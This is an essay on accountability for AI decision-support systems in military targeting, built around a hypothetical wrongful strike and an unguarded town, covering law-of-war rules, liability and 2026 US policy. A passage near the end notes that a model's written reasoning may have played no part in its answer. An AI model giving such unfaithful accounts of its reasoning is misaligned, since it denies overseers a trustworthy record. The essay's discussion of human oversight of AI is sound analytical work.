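|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model treats missing reports as a lack of attacks | The software's defaults | A display that marks unpatrolled sectors as unknown |
| Tester | The model's accuracy across all sectors combined | The choice of tests | Separate results for rarely patrolled sectors |
| Analyst | An informant had placed the bomb-makers in the west | The briefing note | Raising the tip at the briefing |
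| Commander | The two forecasts and the mayor's request | The platoon | Weighing residents' lives as well as his soldiers' |
| State | Its police had left the town in spring | The number of troops and police | Reasonable protection for people it governs |

The last column of each table lists what good practice requires, and the law enforces only some of it.

### The rules on attacks

Three rules govern the strike. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, and protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians.

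*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, traces these rules to a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The treaty mainly covers wars between states, while most counterinsurgency campaigns are fought against armed groups. In those conflicts, equivalent rules bind both sides under customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding.

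The repairman's score measures how closely his data resemble those of known fighters, but the legal test is what he does, and mending a fighter's phone for money is not normally taking part in the fighting. If there is doubt, the treaty requires that a person be considered a civilian, and it doesn't set a percentage above which the doubt disappears.

A commander who is unsure whether a repairman is a fighter can't make up for that doubt by keeping the number of bystanders low. Suppose his staff think there is a 60 percent chance that the man is a fighter, and expect a strike to kill him and two bystanders. On average, such a strike would kill 0.6 fighters and 2.4 civilians. The calculation is a useful warning, but proportionality only matters once the commander has reasonably concluded that the man is a lawful target.

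The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must make these legal judgments. According to the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a commander may take a system's output into account, but relying on one output alone is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. The two "sources" on the commander's slide were both phone records already used to calculate the score, so in effect he relied on one output.

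Responsibility depends largely on how much checking was feasible. A unit under fire may have only four minutes to check a forecast, but four minutes is too short a check before bombing a shopkeeper who keeps regular hours and could be watched for another week. Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, by two ICRC advisers, discusses the American drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The head of US Central Command said that his forces had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life," meaning who comes and goes at a place and when. Faster software wouldn't have solved this, because it can't shorten the days of observation required.

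The rule on precautions doesn't directly bind the developer or the tester, because neither planned the strike. The main rule that could affect their work is Article 36 of the same treaty, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unclear how far Article 36 covers decision-support systems. The ICRC argues that it should cover systems that influence how an army uses its weapons. On that view, a state would have to review the software that scored the repairman, but probably not a forecast used only to place guards.

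### When someone is legally responsible for a strike

A careless strike can break the laws of war without being a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A commander who mistakes a repairman for a fighter doesn't intend to attack a civilian. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness. Under that standard, an officer would be at greater risk of conviction if he knew that half the people on his target list were civilians and kept ordering strikes.

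Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control. Under the Rome Statute, he must have known about the crimes, or had reason to know in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. A subordinate therefore has to commit a crime first. Software can't commit one, and an analyst who makes an honest mistake hasn't. The doctrine would apply if analysts deliberately mislabelled civilians as fighters and the commander found out and did nothing.

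Soldiers also use "command responsibility" more loosely to mean that a commander answers for whatever his unit does. A general can reprimand or remove the commander on that basis without proving a crime, and either outcome is a much more likely result of the strike on the repairman.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders or no individual is found guilty. If the army could feasibly have verified the target and didn't, the state has broken the law and owes reparation, even though the developer, the analyst and the commander each contributed only part of the failure. State responsibility therefore fits the strike on the repairman better than a search for one culprit does.

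His family could still find it very hard to get anything from the state. In September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, had American aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. An informant had indicated that the people around them were insurgents, but dozens of civilians died. German prosecutors closed the criminal case because the colonel had believed no civilians were there. Germany's highest civil court rejected claims for compensation in 2016, and in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate. If the colonel had relied on a score of 92 instead of an informant, the legal outcome could easily have been the same.

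### Why harm from not sending troops is harder to judge

The law of war defines an attack as an act of violence, and leaving a town unguarded isn't one. The insurgents who killed 14 people at the market committed the crime, and they weren't the commander's subordinates. Additional Protocol I does require armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. But the duty is so general that it would rarely settle which of two places should get the only spare platoon.

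Causation is also harder to establish for the deaths at the market than for the repairman, whom the strike plainly killed. If a platoon at the market would have had a 40 percent chance of preventing each of the 14 deaths, it would have saved 5.6 people on average. But each victim would more likely than not have died anyway, so a family could lose in a court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities.

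Human rights law adds a duty to protect people from others. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state fails in this duty if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to someone's life and didn't take reasonable steps within their powers. In other cases, the court has held that a state can be responsible for not taking a measure that had a real prospect of changing the outcome, even without proof that each victim would probably have lived.

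In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights applied the duty to protect life to a warning of an insurgent attack. The case concerned the 2004 school siege in Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. Officials had known several days earlier that militants were planning an attack in the area around the start of the school year, and the court found that they had done too little to prevent it. In 2006, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights likewise held Colombia responsible for failing to protect Pueblo Bello, a town from which paramilitaries had abducted 43 people in 1990. Colombia had helped create the danger by encouraging such groups earlier.

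A 4 percent forecast for the market town is much vaguer than the warning before Beslan, and alone it probably wouldn't establish a real and immediate risk. The informant's tip, the mayor's request and the departure of the police make a stronger case together, though the tip covered the whole west of the district. The state also couldn't defend itself just by citing the low forecast, since it ought to have known that hardly any patrols had visited the sector.

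The court in *Osman* said that this duty must not place an impossible burden on the authorities, and no brigade can guard twelve sectors with one platoon. The duty is also easier to apply to a government protecting its own towns than to a foreign army, which may dispute that its human rights obligations apply abroad. A state could conclude that it is safer not to collect warnings at all. The duty covers risks the authorities ought to have known about, which reduces that temptation but probably doesn't remove it.

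The threshold calculation can show which part of the decision was the commander's own. A platoon in the valley averts 1.5 units of expected loss, as calculated earlier. If an attack on the crowded market would cause 100 units of loss and the platoon would prevent 40 percent of it, then at the forecast probability of 0.04, guarding the town averts 0.04 × 0.4 × 100, or 1.6 units. On those figures, guarding the town was slightly better even with the faulty forecast. If his staff counted only its own casualties and put the loss at 10 units, the town's figure would fall to 0.16. That value would come from the staff rather than the model, so the commander should have to defend it.

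### The accountability gap

An accountability gap exists when no person or body can fairly or practically be made to answer for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would create such gaps. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behavior. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so its maker and operator may both be unable to predict or control it.

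Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the commander didn't choose the target, and no one can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical because fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

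Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons because a person still chooses. But the argument has some force if that person can't see why the software gave a high score, or has no time to check it. Blanchard and Bruun name two problems that could carry over from autonomous weapons. The output of a "black box" is hard to explain, and the "many hands" problem arises when the output reflects decisions by many people over years. The ICRC accepts that both the systems and the way people use them may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility, but insists that responsibility can't pass to a computer.

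One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the commander remains responsible because he chose to rely on the system. Wavell Room notes that the American military's law of war manual also requires people, not weapons, to comply with the law. This reply works fairly well for the strike, because the commander could have asked what the two sources were without understanding the model. But blaming him would be unfair if the slide had falsely listed an informant as one of the sources and he had no way to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control.

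In the town's case, the reply is right about the decision but does little for the victims. The commander knew about the mayor's request and chose the valley, so his superiors can fairly ask him to justify that choice. But he probably broke no rule for which a court could convict him.

Others reply that people can share responsibility even if none of them controlled everything. Suppose the tester, the analyst and the commander each had an even chance of catching the mistake about the repairman. It would get past all three one time in eight, and each could truthfully say that two other people should have caught it. An inquiry can still assign each of them a specific failing, such as approving a circular test or leaving out the police file. Criminal courts can't combine three small failings into one crime, but a state can pay compensation for the combined result.

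Sharing responsibility works less well for the town, because the developer's default, the missing tests, the withheld tip and the shortage of police may each have made only a small difference. It does help prevent a repeat, because each failing has a different remedy. Reprimanding the commander, for example, wouldn't change how the software treats sectors without patrols.

The third reply is that the gap comes from missing evidence and a lack of will, not from learning machines. The strikes in Kabul and Kunduz support this. Neither is known to have depended on a learning system, and commanders could explain why they had fired. After the Kabul strike, the US Air Force's inspector general found errors but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. If armies rarely punish mistakes they can explain, a more transparent model won't by itself make them punish those mistakes.

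Better records would probably close most of the gap in accountability for the strike. In some wrong strikes, though, everyone will have acted reasonably on the information available, and the fair response is compensation rather than punishment. For the town, good records might show exactly what went wrong, but the law might still give no court or agency the power to act on it, and better software wouldn't change that.

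### American policy in late 2026

The main American policy on autonomy in war is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department last revised in January 2023. According to a department summary, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," and must perform reliably under realistic conditions.

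The directive doesn't cover software that scores a repairman or colors a map. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that policymakers have paid such software little attention because they wrongly presume that it preserves human judgment. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive with four requirements:

- a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force
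- careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage
- logs and readable records of the system's reasoning
- a legal review of decision-support systems as a means or method of warfare

These rules would have helped in the strike case if the named person could have demanded more than four minutes per file. Without that power, the named person would mainly have been someone chosen in advance to take the blame. The requirement for a named person wouldn't have applied to the town, because the brigade didn't attack anyone there.

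Others also find the directive too narrow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, proposes treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, calls the directive's scope insufficient. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot missile system, which can change categories when someone changes a setting. In manual mode an operator decides whether to engage a target, and in "auto-fire" mode the system does.

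In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by September 3, followed by annual reviews. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the update was still pending on July 24 and describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. An inquiry would have to establish which edition applied on the day of the decision.

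The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and called for new policy on governing such systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the policy will keep systems controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability. That is a sensible aim, but the repairman's family would need to know who is accountable.

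Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 9, 2026, is mostly about adopting AI faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it gave the Pentagon's AI office authority to remove barriers to data access, which could help provide a model with the incident reports it lacks. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the memorandum also requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

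A developer that is not allowed to restrict how an army uses its model has a better argument that the state should answer for that use. The developer still owes the army an honest account of the model's faults. Terms that permit "any lawful use" protect people only as far as the law does, and the law provides very little protection for a town left unguarded.

The Pentagon also approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," whereas today a person initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also warns against relying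 too much on AI without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same investigation.

The doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm, but its effect will depend on who applies it. In March 2025, American news outlets reported that the Pentagon planned to close offices that work on this, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had established by law. Closing them would remove people who could have asked why the repairman was on the list.

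### International positions

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers more than weapons. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and the evidence on how well such training works is mostly indirect. An inquiry could still use the declaration as a standard when asking whether the commander had ever learned how the model treats missing reports.

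The ICRC wants users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, compare it with another source and take enough time to decide. By these criteria, the state that allowed four minutes per file bears much of the blame for the strike. The ICRC's recommendations mainly concern decisions to use force, so they are less helpful for the town.

UN talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts in Geneva has discussed since 2016. The General Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. When Blanchard and Bruun wrote in June 2025, no multilateral forum was dedicated to decision-support systems. They set out three options:

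| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons | States can use a decade of expertise | The talks would cover only a narrow part of the subject or become superficial |
| Start a separate process | States can consider data, surveillance and human rights | It would need time and money, and its rules might conflict with those for weapons |
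| Cover them only in general talks on military AI | Flexibility | The results would probably be too general to reduce specific risks |

Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process but don't claim that it is clearly best. For the strike, the first option might be enough, because the weapons talks have already produced draft measures on audit trails, chains of command and investigations. But a forum limited to the use of force probably wouldn't discuss the town.

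### The record an inquiry would need

An investigator has to reconstruct what people knew before the outcome, but both the model and people's memories will change. The army therefore has to save the record when the decision is made.

| Record | What it could settle about the strike | What it could settle about the town |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether someone had lowered the cutoff | Whether the model counted missing reports as zero attacks |
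| Data as they stood that day | Whether the police file was available | How many patrols had visited the sector |
| Forecast as shown | Whether the commander saw "92" or "confirmed" | Whether he saw 4 percent or a green square |
| Dissent | Whether the analyst raised her doubt | Whether anyone mentioned the informant's tip |
| Order | Who approved the strike, and how long they took | Where the platoon went, and whose request the commander refused |
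| Reason | Why he didn't have the man watched or arrested | Why he considered the valley more important |
| Outcome | Who died, and how investigators identified them | What happened in the town, in the valley and in sectors without an attack |

The Pentagon already requires part of this in software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and they remain fully accountable for the code. The instruction doesn't cover forecasts, and it wouldn't require anyone to keep the slide or record the analyst's doubt, but it is evidence that the department considers at least the first two rows of the table practical.

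Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to preserve models' readable reasoning, but this reasoning calls for more caution because a model's written explanation may have played no part in its answer. They therefore suggest that acquisition rules could require "faithful" reasoning records.

Decisions not to send troops are the most likely to go unrecorded, because nobody issues an order. Across its twelve sectors, the brigade decides 624 times a year whether to send troops, and recording every decision would take about 21 hours a year at two minutes each. The entry for the market town might read "4 percent, two patrols since June, mayor's request refused, platoon to valley." Someone outside the commander's chain of command should keep a timestamped copy, so that nobody can rewrite the reason to look better after an attack.

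Investigators also have to avoid judging the decision by its result. A panel of officers could read the file on the town along with ten files from quiet weeks, without knowing which one ended in an attack. If they consider most of the eleven decisions equally reasonable, the commander probably wasn't unusually careless, though the brigade's general practice may still have been bad.

### Secrecy and outside review

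Armies have good reasons to keep some of this record secret. Publishing the analyst's note could get the informant killed, and insurgents who knew the deployment threshold could stay just below it. But these reasons don't justify hiding everything, because insurgents would learn much less from the number of wrongful strikes in the previous year, the time allowed for each file and the rule on how many sources an analyst needs.

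NDTV reports that the April 2026 targeting doctrine isn't classified, yet the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Outsiders can't read the current rules, so they can't check whether an officer followed them.

Inspectors can see secret files and interview staff soon after a strike, so they are in the best position to find out what happened. But they often report to the department they are investigating. An inspector could find that officials had halved the time allowed for each file, and those same officials might decide what to do with the finding.

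Courts are more independent, but they can act only if someone has a legal claim and the judges agree to hear it. In 2017, a US appeals court refused to hear a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a 2012 drone strike, because it regarded the decision to strike as a political question. A court could review secret evidence in a closed hearing, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the family. This would limit what the family learns, but it would be much better than no hearing.

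Legislatures can examine patterns that no single case would reveal, including towns left unguarded. They can also pay for more analysts or make funding conditional on better records. In a letter of June 12, 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new directive shortened testing or limited human judgment. Gallego (2026) was concerned about American and allied forces, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also objected to the compressed schedule. A law can force an answer in a way that one senator's letter can't. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The annual defense bill was not yet final in early October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

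A workable arrangement would give inspectors the full record immediately, let courts see it in closed session and send legislators yearly figures on errors, including attacks in places where the forecast risk was low. The army could also tell families more than it usually does without naming an informant. It could tell the repairman's widow that it had mistaken her husband's customers for his comrades, and the mayor that almost nobody had been watching the roads into his town.
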